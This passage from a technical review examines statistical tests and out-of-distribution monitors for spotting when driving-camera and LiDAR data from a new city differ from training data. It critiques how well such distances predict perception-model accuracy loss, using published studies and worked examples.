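| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 200.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.5 | 91 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 100.5 | 199 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.5 | 364 |

Keeping only 10 of every 400 frames loses almost no information, while doubling the number of drives doubles the information. A team should therefore collect many short drives in the target city instead of a few long ones. It can also thin its frames before computing MMD, which avoids most of the computation. The correlation will differ between quantities, and the formula applies to a mean, so it is only a rough guide for MMD or a classifier's accuracy.

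The error is large enough to reverse a conclusion. With 20,000 independent test frames, a classifier accuracy above 50.6% would be significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's errors are correlated within drives to the same degree, the frames are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the threshold rises to 58.2%.

Shuffling single frames in a permutation test makes the same mistake. It scatters every drive across both groups, so the shuffled groups look almost identical. The real groups consist of whole drives, so they will differ more than the shuffled ones even if both real groups come from the same city. The team should shuffle whole drives instead. *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) does something similar for maps, where neighbouring points resemble each other. It moves blocks of points between regions before recalculating MMD.

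Shuffling drives also shows when a team has too few of them. Three source drives and three target drives can form two groups of three in 20 ways. MMD doesn't change when the groups swap places, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. With four drives on each side, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

For a classifier test, the team has to put each drive entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise individual drives and score well even if the cities don't differ. To get a p-value with little computation, the team can train the classifier once, average its probabilities over each test drive, and shuffle the source and target labels among the test drives.

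A team can also calibrate the test on source drives. Suppose it has 200 held-out source drives and 50 target drives. It randomly splits the source drives into groups of 150 and 50, computes the statistic between the two groups, and repeats this several hundred times. Then it computes the statistic between 150 of the source drives and the 50 target drives. If the result exceeds 95% of the source-only values, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The team can also compare the result with the ordinary variation between groups of source drives.

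These source-only comparisons can expose a faulty test. If the test gives p below 0.05 in half of them instead of about one in twenty, it is probably treating frames as independent. Drives may not be independent either. If one vehicle recorded ten drives on the same rainy day, it is better to shuffle whole days than individual drives.

### A tiny p-value can go with a small difference

With enough drives, a test will detect any difference its embedding captures, even one too small to matter. The p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so a team needs a separate measure of size. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, demonstrate this on artificial data in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. They drew 20,000 numbers from a source distribution and compared them with numbers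 from three target distributions. One target was identical to the source, one replaced 10% of the source with a narrow bump, and one had an entirely different shape.

| Target | Classifier accuracy | KS p-value | MMD p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 49.9% | 0.916 | 0.951 |
| 10% replaced | 53.1% | 5.36 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.016 |
| Different shape | 64.9% | 0 | 0.016 |

In the second case, the KS p-value was about 10⁻³⁶, but the classifier was right only 53.1% of the time. With 20,000 numbers in each sample, a p-value that small corresponds to a gap of about 6 percentage points between the cumulative curves. With 200 in each, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.8.

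The MMD p-value, in contrast, was 0.016 for both the small and the large difference. Lu and colleagues ran between 60 and 80 shuffles, and the lowest p-value that 60 shuffles can give is 1/61, or 0.016. More shuffles would have lowered both p-values, but a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference.

The accuracy of the classifier does measure size, through a quantity called total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a classifier answers "source" for every example in some region A and "target" everywhere else. With equal numbers of source and target examples, its accuracy is

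½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)),

where P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of source and target examples that fall in A. The best possible classifier picks the region where P(A) − Q(A) is largest, and that largest difference is the total variation distance. The distance therefore equals twice the best classifier's advantage over chance:

TV(P, Q) = 2 × (best accuracy − ½).

A real classifier may not find the best region, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance between the two distributions. An accuracy of 64.9% implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.149, or 0.298, and an accuracy of 53.1% implies at least 0.062. In the second case, nine tenths of the target distribution is the same as the source, so the true distance can't exceed 0.10 and the classifier detected well over half of it.

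Xu used an MMD test to compare daytime training images from BDD100K with real night images, and treated the p-value as a measure of how much the two sets differed. The test used 1,000 images from each set and a simple linear compression of the pixels, and the p-value averaged 0.03 over 30 repeats. After Xu added imitation night images to the training data, the average rose to 0.15, which Xu interprets as proof that the sets had become significantly more alike. They may well have, but the MMD values themselves would have shown by how much. Day and night images are obviously different, so an average p-value of 0.03 also suggests that the compressed pixels made a weak test.

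### Road tests: finding the difference and correcting for it

Lu and colleagues then applied the classifier test to recordings from automated vehicles on public roads. They wanted to compare software versions fairly, since a version can seem better because it was driven in easier traffic. Each example is a driving scenario rather than a camera image. It is described by the positions, headings and speeds of the test vehicle and the traffic around it, along with features of the road. A network compresses this description into 64 numbers.

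The main dataset has about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another road user cuts in. Each comparison used the same driving software and was either between different weeks in one region or between different regions in one week. The classifier's accuracy was about 53.4% across weeks and 66.5% across regions, which implies total variation distances of at least 0.07 and 0.33.

All six types of classifier that Lu and colleagues tried distinguished regions more accurately than weeks, but their accuracies varied. The average was 65.8% for regions and 54.9% for weeks, and the average for weeks fell to 52.6% with less training data. Distances are therefore comparable only if they come from the same classifier design and the same amount of training data.

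The study's error bounds treat segments as independent. If segments from one drive were in both the training and test sets, some of the small difference between weeks could come from the classifier recognising drives. Running the same test on two halves of a single week, split by drive, would show the size of this effect. The difference between regions is probably too large to explain this way.

Lu and colleagues look for the source of a difference only when the difference is moderate. They make a cautious lower estimate of the classifier's advantage over chance. They stop if it is below 1 percentage point, because there is little to find, or above 10, because the sets differ almost everywhere. Otherwise, they examine each scenario's nearest neighbours in the 64-dimensional space. They flag a neighbourhood if target scenarios make up significantly more or less than half of the neighbours,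 and they merge flagged neighbourhoods that overlap.

When comparing two weeks of recordings, the method found changes that a person can understand. One week had more U-turns because the test routes had changed, large vehicles cut in more often in the other week, and temporary roadworks made the test vehicle slow down at one place. But the method is sensitive to the choice of embedding. When Lu and colleagues used an embedding of 10 numbers instead of 64, the flagged regions barely overlapped with the original regions, and with 128 numbers the method flagged none, although the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed.

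The flagged regions can also be used to correct estimates made from the source data, by reweighting its scenarios. If a region contains 5% of the source scenarios and 10% of the target ones, each source scenario in it gets a weight of 2, and scenarios outside the flagged regions keep a weight of 1. If uncomfortable driving occurs in 20% of scenarios in that region and 5% elsewhere, the source rate is 5.75% and the true target rate is 6.5%. The weighted source rate is (0.10 × 20% + 0.95 × 5%)/1.05, or 6.4%, which is much closer to the target rate. Lu and colleagues cap the weights so that a few scenarios can't dominate the estimate.

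They tested the correction on whole days of driving, each with about 90,000 scenarios. They used the first day to predict how often uncomfortable driving would occur on the next two.

| | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 1.149% | 1.176% |
| Prediction from day 1, unweighted | 1.100% | 1.100% |
| Prediction from day 1, weighted | 1.141% | 1.165% |
| Relative error, unweighted | 4.2% | 6.5% |
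| Relative error, weighted | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Even before the improvement, the errors were close to what chance would produce. A rate of 1.1% means about 1,000 events a day, and two counts of that size typically differ by 4% or 5% even under identical conditions. The weighted predictions have smaller errors than this noise would normally allow. This could be luck, or it could be because Lu and colleagues calculate discomfort from the same trajectories that go into the embedding, so the embedding may almost determine the score.

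The correction would be harder to apply to a perception model. It requires scenarios with the same embedding to have the same expected score in both sets, but whether a detector misses a pedestrian can depend on details that an embedding of the whole scene may leave out, such as the contrast between a coat and the wall behind it. The correction also requires source examples of everything in the target set, so if the source set has only daytime recordings, reweighting them cannot show how the model would score at night.

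The distance may also be less informative for images. Two regions that a classifier could tell apart in 66.5% of traffic scenarios might be distinguishable in nearly every camera frame, from the road markings or vegetation alone. Accuracy would then be close to 100% for almost any new city, so the team could not use it to rank cities. MMD can still vary when the sets no longer overlap, but a larger value does not necessarily mean that the model performs worse. Even in the road tests, the rate of uncomfortable driving fell only from 6.24% to 6.08% between two weeks separated by a distance of at least 0.07.

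## Scoring single images for unfamiliarity

A source-or-target classifier can rank the target frames, but the team has to train a new one for every city. The team fits an unfamiliarity score once, using only source images, and can then score any single image from a stored recording or a vehicle on the road. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compares many such scores on driving images. The paper calls the scorer a monitor because it is meant to run in the vehicle, but the calculation is the same before deployment.

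### Fitting a density to the source images

The method has four steps:

1. Convert every source image into an embedding with a vision foundation model, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Fit a probability density p to the embeddings, which is high where source images are common and low where they are rare.
3. Embed each target image and calculate log p at that point.
4. Flag the image if log p is below a threshold.

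A Gaussian mixture describes the source images as K overlapping clouds. The density of an embedding f is

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ · N(f; μₖ, Cₖ),

where N is the normal density, μₖ is the centre of cloud k, Cₖ is its covariance (its size and shape), and πₖ is its share of the images. A standard algorithm, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating how far each image belongs to each cloud and refitting the clouds.

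Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the source images are city streets centred on 0, half are motorways centred on 10, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. An image at 0 has a log density of −1.6, while one at 5 has −13.4. A score based on distance from the average source embedding would wrongly rate the image at 5 as more familiar, because the average is 5.

Fitting the mixture takes a lot of data. With 768-dimensional embeddings, each Gaussian has about 296,000 parameters, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images. Keser and colleagues therefore choose K, the number of Gaussians, with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises every extra parameter.

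A normalizing flow learns an invertible function g that turns the source embeddings into a standard normal distribution. The density is then

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J(f)|,

where J(f) is the matrix of derivatives of g at f. The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. If the embeddings were single numbers with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, g could be (f − 10)/2. An embedding of 14 would map to 2, where the normal density is 0.054. Multiplying by the derivative, 1/2, gives a density of 0.027.

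Real embeddings need a more flexible g. Keser and colleagues use a design called Real-NVP, which splits the embedding into two halves, leaves x₁ alone and changes x₂ to

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t are small neural networks. Because x₁ stays the same, the flow can recompute s and t and undo the step exactly, however complicated they are. The log of the determinant is simply the sum of the numbers in s(x₁). Stacking several steps and reordering the numbers in between lets the flow change all of them.

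Keser and colleagues also tried simpler scores, such as the average similarity to all source images and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary between typical and unusual images.

### Setting the threshold

A common threshold accepts 95% of held-out source images. The FPR95 is the share of shifted images that this threshold also accepts. It is 0% for a perfect scoring method and 95% for random guessing.

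This threshold flags 5% of familiar images by design, so most flags can be false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 target frames are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 16%, the monitor flags 84 of them and 495 familiar frames. Before deployment, the team can check how far the flagged share of the target set exceeds 5% and use the ranking to choose which frames to inspect.

The 95% threshold can be set without shifted images. But in a longer version of the paper, Keser and colleagues say they set the monitor's decision threshold using a few familiar and a few shifted samples. A team that does this needs examples of a shift in advance, and the threshold may not suit other shifts. The FPR95 figures below don't depend on those samples, but they are still somewhat optimistic because Keser and colleagues compared 19 versions of four foundation models, with five scoring methods each,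 and identified the best combination from its results on the shifted test images.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

For synthetic weather, new objects and Indian roads, Keser and colleagues fitted the monitors to Cityscapes training images and used Cityscapes validation images as the familiar ones. For real weather, they fitted separate monitors to ACDC's clear-weather images, so a change of camera model or region can't explain those results. The published conference paper reads as if these monitors had also used Cityscapes, but the appendix to the longer version specifies ACDC.

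The table shows the FPR95 (in percent) of a normalizing flow on four embeddings. Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects described in words. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Embedding | Light synthetic fog | Dense synthetic fog | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 36 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 35 | 4 |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67 | 21 | 4 | 23 | 22 | 3 |
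| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52 | 9 | 35 | 27 | 58 | 34 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 83 | 54 | 46 | 31 | 58 | 28 |

Grounding DINO with a flow was the best combination overall. It caught all the densely fogged images but missed about a third of the lightly fogged ones. The dense setting is four times as strong, so by the earlier fog formula, an object that keeps 80% of its contrast in the light fog keeps only 41% in the dense fog.

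The same monitor caught essentially all the synthetic rain images but accepted 35% of the real ones. The synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, while Keser and colleagues describe ACDC's rain images as mostly wet roads after the rain, so a monitor that passes a test with synthetic drops could miss a wet street. CLIP with a one-class support vector machine accepted only 14% of the real rain images, but a team couldn't have known to prefer it without real rain images to test on.

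The results for real fog, rain and snow may also be inflated. ACDC's camera was behind the windscreen only in those conditions, so a monitor could partly be detecting the glass. The night images don't have this problem, and Grounding DINO accepted only 2% of them.

### The embedding decides which shifts are visible

If the embedding barely changes when fog appears, no density fitted to it can detect the fog. The DINOv2 monitor in the table accepted 83% of the lightly fogged images, not far from the 95% expected by chance. But it accepted none of the images from the Indian Driving Dataset, so the flow can detect a shift using this embedding. The fogged images are Cityscapes photographs with fog added, so they show the same streets through the same camera, while the Indian images differ in both.

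A plausible reason is that DINOv2's training made its embeddings less sensitive to weather. The training rewards similar embeddings for differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of one picture, and light fog changes a picture in a similar way. Keser and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the older DINO was trained similarly but accepted only 9% of the densely fogged images, compared with 54% for DINOv2. DINOv2's training data also included Cityscapes and ACDC, which might have affected its results.

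A perception model benefits from being insensitive to fog, and this may help explain why the DINOv2-based segmentation methods lose so little accuracy in fog. A team whose perception model is built on DINOv2 might reasonably accept a monitor that misses light fog. But if the perception model is an older network that fog harms, the same monitor would miss a shift that matters. The monitor's embedding has to respond to whatever harms the perception model in use. The team can check this by altering some labelled source images and seeing whether the monitor's score falls along with the model's accuracy.

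New objects are a harder test, since most of the image stays the same. *Lost and Found* is a set of German street images with hazards such as lost cargo on the road. According to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), it shares lighting, camera settings and region with Cityscapes. Grounding DINO with a flow accepted 16% of these images as familiar, and CLIP with a Gaussian mixture accepted 23%. On Cityscapes photographs with objects added by an image generator, Grounding DINO's FPR95 was 2% with a flow, 58% with a mixture and 82% with similarity to the average image. The choice of density can therefore matter as much as the embedding.

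These figures don't prove that the monitors reacted to the objects. The *Lost and Found* streets could differ from those in Cityscapes in other ways, and the generator may leave traces in the pixels. A fair control would use photographs of the same streets without the objects, and photographs to which the generator had added ordinary cars.

Grounding DINO's larger encoder processed 16 full-size images a second on one data-centre GPU, so scoring 20,000 frames would take about 20 minutes.

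### Scores from the perception model itself

A team can also calculate an unfamiliarity score from the perception model, without a foundation model. Many of these scores use its confidence. A segmentation network gives each pixel a raw score z for every class and then converts these into probabilities. The energy score is

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c),

summed over the classes c. With three classes, raw scores of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of −10.0, and scores of 2, 1 and 1 give −2.6. Higher energy is supposed to indicate a less familiar input. MaxLogit uses only the largest raw score, and entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

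Other methods use the network's internal features or gradients. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) measures how far an image is from the closest training images in the network's feature space. GradNorm measures the size of the gradient that would push the network's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. This gradient tends to be larger for familiar images.

Keser and colleagues tested these scores on a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes. The table gives the FPR95 in percent. The encoder in the second-to-last row has the same design as Grounding DINO's but was trained only on ImageNet, an older and narrower collection of labelled photographs.

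| Score | Lost and Found | Painted-in objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| MaxLogit | 60 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Entropy | 88 | 86 | 90 | 86 |
| KNN | 78 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| GradNorm | 43 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Flow, ImageNet encoder | 44 | 53 | 35 | 5 |
| Flow, Grounding DINO | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The energy score was no better than chance on any of the four shifts. Small objects cover too few pixels to change an average much, but dense fog affects nearly the whole image. Either the network stayed confident in the fog, or the method of combining pixel scores hid the change, in which case another implementation might do better.

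GradNorm did almost as well as the best foundation model on dense synthetic fog and rain, but no better than chance on the painted-in objects. A team with access to its model's weights could use it as a second check for changes that affect the whole image, since it takes little compute, though these tests don't include real weather.

The advantage of foundation models also depends on the encoder. Grounding DINO clearly beat its ImageNet counterpart, but with the smaller ResNet-50, flows on CLIP and ImageNet embeddings did about equally well on dense fog, at 23% and 25%. The conference paper prints 53% for CLIP here, apparently a copying error, because that figure matches the support vector machine's result in the longer version's full tables.

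### Whether unfamiliar images contain more errors

To see whether a monitor can pick out images with more errors, Keser and colleagues scored the Indian images with the Grounding DINO flow, fitted to Cityscapes. They then tested three DeepLabv3+ networks, also trained on Cityscapes, on the most familiar 75%, 50% and 25% of the images. The table gives mIoU.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
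|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

The flow had no access to these networks, yet all three did better on the images it ranked as more familiar, so the ranking contains some information about errors. Applying the threshold would lose that information here, because it would reject practically every Indian image, and a flag would show only that the image looks different from the German ones.

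The ranking seems better at finding the easiest images than the hardest. If mIoU were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, ResNet-50 would score about 49 on the most familiar quarter of the images, then 44, 40 and 40 on the next three. A team that labels only the least familiar images might therefore find only a few more errors than if it sampled from the whole less familiar half.

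It is also unclear why the familiar images are easier. They may resemble the training data more, or they may show wide, tidy roads that any model would segment well. Testing a model trained on Indian images on the same quarters would help separate these explanations, but Keser and colleagues don't report this test. Part of the gain in mIoU could also come from a different mix of classes in the images kept. mIoU rose by 5.8 points, while the average share of each class's pixels that ResNet-50 labeled correctly rose by only 2.4, from 62.8 to 65.2. Unlike IoU, that share doesn't depend directly on how common each class is.

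Discarding three quarters of the images closed only about a tenth of ResNet-50's gap to a perfect score. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment assumes a perfect fallback for the rejected images, such as a completely reliable human driver. They also don't compare the flow with keeping the images on which the network is most confident. That comparison matters because methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at finding a model's errors, as *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports from earlier studies.

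### Rejecting pixels instead of images

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, studied the trade-off between errors and rejection with a score based on the network's own outputs. For each class, they took training pixels that the network had classified correctly and calculated the mean μ and covariance S of its 19 class probabilities. A new pixel with output o has the Mahalanobis distance

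√((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

from the class the network predicts. This measures how unusual the output is, allowing for the normal spread and correlation of the probabilities. Rejecting pixels above a chosen distance lowers coverage, the share of labelled pixels that still receive a prediction. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 minus IoU and set an example requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage.

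They tested three Cityscapes-trained networks on Cityscapes, KITTI-360 (from Karlsruhe), Audi's A2D2 (from south-east Germany) and BDD100K. The table shows two of the networks.

| Test set | PSPNet, IoU | PSPNet, coverage at 15% risk | DeepLabv3+, IoU | DeepLabv3+, coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5 | 99.2% | 81.0 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8 | 86.2% | 74.7 | 93.5% |
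| A2D2 | 59.4 | 0.3% | 68.8 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9 | 0.1% | 57.5 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1 | 0.2% | 57.3 | 0.1% |

Rejection worked well in Karlsruhe, where the networks were already fairly accurate. On BDD100K, both networks had to reject nearly everything to meet the limit. DeepLabv3+ could keep half of the pixels there only at a risk of 28.6%.

The distance also became worse at identifying errors as the shift grew, so a confidence-based score can fail when a team most needs it. For PSPNet, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, fell from 0.89 on Cityscapes to 0.63 on the American images. On several test sets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because it removed correct pixels before wrong ones.

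Different labelling rules probably explain some of the losses. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes rules closely, while A2D2 divides some classes more finely. Coverage is measured in pixels rather than objects, so a network could keep 90% of the pixels by labelling the road, buildings and sky, and still reject every distant pedestrian.

These results are a best case, because Henriksson and colleagues adjusted the range of thresholds to each image and needed the labels to find which threshold met the 15% limit. Without target labels, a team would have to choose the threshold on source images and apply it to the target images. It could use statistical methods to choose one that keeps the expected error rate below a limit, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds only for data distributed like the calibration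 data. In the camera-detection studies it cites, the calibration and test data came from the same dataset, so these studies don't show whether a threshold remains valid in a new city.

Under covariate shift, the team can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration images, much as Lu and colleagues did with their driving scenarios. But the Grounding DINO flow separated Cityscapes from the Indian images almost completely, so a team moving between those datasets would have hardly any suitable calibration images to reweight.

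## Whether a larger measured difference means a worse model

A team with recordings from five candidate cities could measure how much each city's recordings differ from the source set and start with the city that differs least. That makes sense only if the model loses more accuracy in cities that differ more. A few studies of camera models have found roughly this pattern, though in a small number of datasets.

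### Studies in which distance and error rose together

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, trained an autoencoder on the same images as a segmentation network. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one keeps about one number for every 96 in a Cityscapes image, so it has to learn what source images usually contain, and it should rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately. The quality of a rebuilt image is its peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

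PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The autoencoder trained on Cityscapes averaged 29.55 dB on its training images and 20.13 dB on KITTI. These figures correspond to typical pixel errors of about 8.5 and 25.

The mismatch score uses the earth mover's distance to compare the histograms of PSNR values on the source and target images. This distance is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. The table shows each score next to how far the segmentation network's mIoU fell below its mIoU on its own training images.

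| Trained on | Tested on | Mismatch score, dB | mIoU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes validation | 1.31 | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K validation | 8.29 | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K training | 8.53 | 58.1 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K validation | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes training | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes validation | 0.74 | 9.9 |
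| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.77 | 9.7 |

Löhdefink and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of datasets and −1 if they disagree on every pair. τ was 0.6 for the Cityscapes network and 0.8 for the BDD100K network, which they describe as a strong correlation.

The evidence is weaker than these values suggest. Each ranking has five entries, and one is the network's own training set, where both the mismatch and the loss are zero by definition. Without the training set, τ falls to 0.33 and 0.67, and a random ordering of the other four datasets would reach at least those values 38% and 17% of the time. For the Cityscapes network, KITTI had the largest mismatch score, but the loss on KITTI was little more than half the loss on BDD100K. The histograms also added nothing here, because every score in the table is within 0.01 dB of the plain difference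 in average PSNR.

*Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Hell, Hinz and colleagues, 2021) compared three unfamiliarity scores with the errors of a network that estimates depth from driving images. In their tests, reconstruction error, the quantity behind the mismatch score, could not separate familiar from unfamiliar data in every scenario, possibly because some unfamiliar images are easy to compress. Fog, for example, removes fine detail, so an autoencoder may rebuild a foggy street well even if its training images contained no fog.

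The other two scores correlated highly with the depth errors. One measures how much better the autoencoder would model an image if it were refitted to that image alone. The other measures distance in a feature space that a network learned without labels. But a high correlation can arise simply because the unfamiliar images have both higher scores and larger errors than the familiar ones, so it doesn't show that the scores can rank one unfamiliar city against another.

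The most impressive result comes from *Visual DNA* by Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues (2023), who tested whether the distances between datasets could predict which training set works best for a given test set. They passed each dataset through a fixed, general-purpose vision network and recorded a histogram of activations for each of its 9,984 neurons. The distance between two datasets is the earth mover's distance between their histograms, averaged over the neurons. They compared the predictions with measured scores from Lambert and colleagues, who had trained one segmentation design separately on each of seven datasets and tested each version on all seven.

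Ramtoula and colleagues measured the error of a predicted ranking by comparing the mIoU of the training set at each rank with the mIoU of the one that belonged there. The average difference was 0.76 points, against 14.93 for random orderings. With seven training sets and seven test sets, an average of 0.76 could come from one swap per test set between training sets 2.7 points apart. It could also come from one swap for a single test set between training sets 18.6 points apart, with everything else in the right order.

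Four of the seven datasets show streets (BDD100K, Cityscapes, IDD and Mapillary), two show varied everyday scenes, and one shows the insides of rooms. The scores therefore range from 0.2, for a model trained on Cityscapes and tested on rooms, to 69.7, for one trained on Mapillary and tested on Cityscapes. Any measure that separates streets from rooms will get much of this ranking right, and the average error doesn't show how well the distances rank the four street datasets. The task is also different from the team's, because it involves choosing among several training sets for one target, whereas a team before deployment has one model and wants to know how much accuracy it will lose.

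The choice of network mattered more than the choice of distance. In Ramtoula and colleagues' test, general-purpose features predicted perception errors far better than features from a segmentation network trained on all seven datasets, with ranking errors of 0.76 and 9.40 respectively. The distance also needs little data. In a comparison of two collections of everyday scenes, it stabilized after about 400 images, while the Fréchet distance, a common alternative, needed 10,000.

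Much of the remaining evidence comes from artificial changes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that most papers on detecting shift while a system runs add perturbations to test images. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) trained a driving model on images from a game engine and concluded that accuracy can't be expected to hold beyond a threshold found by experiment. It proposes handing control to a human beyond that threshold. Such a threshold is plausible for one kind of change, because thicker fog both moves the images further from the source data and hides more of the road. But a threshold set for fog may not work for a new camera or a new country.

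### One distance for two directions and two tasks

Most of the distances described so far, including MMD, total variation distance and the histogram distance in *Visual DNA*, give the same value if the source and target sets swap places. The loss of accuracy can depend on which set the model was trained on. Suppose one set is half day and half night images, and another contains only daytime images. Suppose also that a model errs on 10% of images from conditions it has trained on and 40% of images from other conditions. The total variation distance between the sets is 0.5 in both directions, but a model trained on the mixed set errs on 10% of the daytime set, while one trained on the daytime set errs on 25% of the mixed set.

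The LiDAR detectors that Wang and colleagues tested show the same effect on real data. The table gives the AP gap between these detectors and a local model for unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

| Trained on → tested on | Gap in bird's-eye view | Gap in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Lyft | 1.2 | 49.1 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 9.9 | 14.2 |

In bird's-eye view, the detector trained on Lyft scored 63.5 on nuScenes, while the one trained on nuScenes scored 73.4. That gap is about eight times as large as the gap when the nuScenes detector was tested on Lyft. Wang and colleagues suggest that sensor quality matters more when a detector is tested than when it is trained. The detector trained on sparse nuScenes scans did well on Lyft's denser scans, but the detector trained on Lyft did poorly on the sparse ones.

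A distance that depends on direction could assign these two moves different values, but it couldn't rank them correctly for both scores, because the move from Lyft to nuScenes is the worse of the two in bird's-eye view and the better in 3D. Both scores use the same laser scans and differ only in how they define a correct detection.

The same problem arises when models perform different tasks. In Sun and colleagues' simulated scenes, the segmentation model did worse in rain than in fog, while the camera detector did much worse in fog than in rain. A distance based on the images alone has one value for fog and one for rain, so it must rank the two conditions wrongly for one of the models. To avoid this, the distance has to take account of the model and the score the team cares about.

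### Alarms without losses, and losses without alarms

Löhdefink and colleagues propose setting a threshold for their score at twice the mismatch of held-out images from the source, which gives 2.62 dB for Cityscapes and 1.02 dB for BDD100K. They say that a score beyond the threshold always indicates a critical shift. For the BDD100K network, KITTI scores 3.77 dB, well above the threshold, while the Cityscapes validation images score 0.74 dB, below it. Yet the network's performance fell by similar amounts on both, 9.7 points on KITTI and 9.9 on Cityscapes.

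Passing the check also did not show that the BDD100K network was good enough for Cityscapes. It scored 43.9 there, 22.8 points below the network trained on Cityscapes, which scored 66.7. The Cityscapes network trailed by almost the same amount on BDD100K, 22.3 points, but its mismatch was 8.29 dB, far over the threshold. The larger mismatch did match the larger drop from accuracy on the source dataset, which was 40.0 points for the Cityscapes network and 5.1 for the BDD100K network, measured between validation sets. A team could therefore use a score like this as a warning that accuracy will fall below its level on the source dataset, but not to decide whether local training data is worth buying.

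Embedding-based checks are likely to flag shifts that don't reduce a model's performance, because embeddings respond to many things that have no effect on the model. When Ramtoula and colleagues ranked BDD100K images by their distance from Cityscapes, images with rain on the windscreen were distant, which seems useful. But images in the middle of the ranking tended to have nothing obviously wrong with them and differed only in brightness and colour. These differences may be harmless to a network trained on images with varied colours.

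Ramtoula and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of a chosen attribute from the distance. They weighted each neuron so that photographs with and without the attribute had almost no distance between them, while other differences still counted. On photographs of faces, with attributes such as hats and glasses, this removed 95.5% of the distance due to the chosen attribute and changed the distances for the other attributes by 9.6% on average. A driving team could try the same with the weather tags in BDD100K, to compare two cities without the effect of their weather. The team would first need labels to check that differences in weather don't harm its model.

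Passing the test could mislead, as with the imitation night images in Xu's experiment. They raised the average p-value from 0.03 to 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the all-daytime model trained with them still scored 7.6 points lower at night than the model trained on an even mixture of real images.

Xu doesn't state which augmented training set the test used. The paper's formula combines real and imitation night images, but the all-daytime model was trained without real ones. If the tested set included real night images, they may account for part of the rise in the p-value. If it didn't, then the training set passed the test even though the model trained on it was still well behind.

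It is also doubtful that an average p-value of 0.15 counts as a pass. If two sets come from the same distribution, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average over many repeats should be close to 0.5. If Xu's 30 repeats were independent, that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so 0.15 would be strong evidence that the sets still differed. The repeats aren't fully independent because they draw on the same pool of images, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.15 and 0.5.

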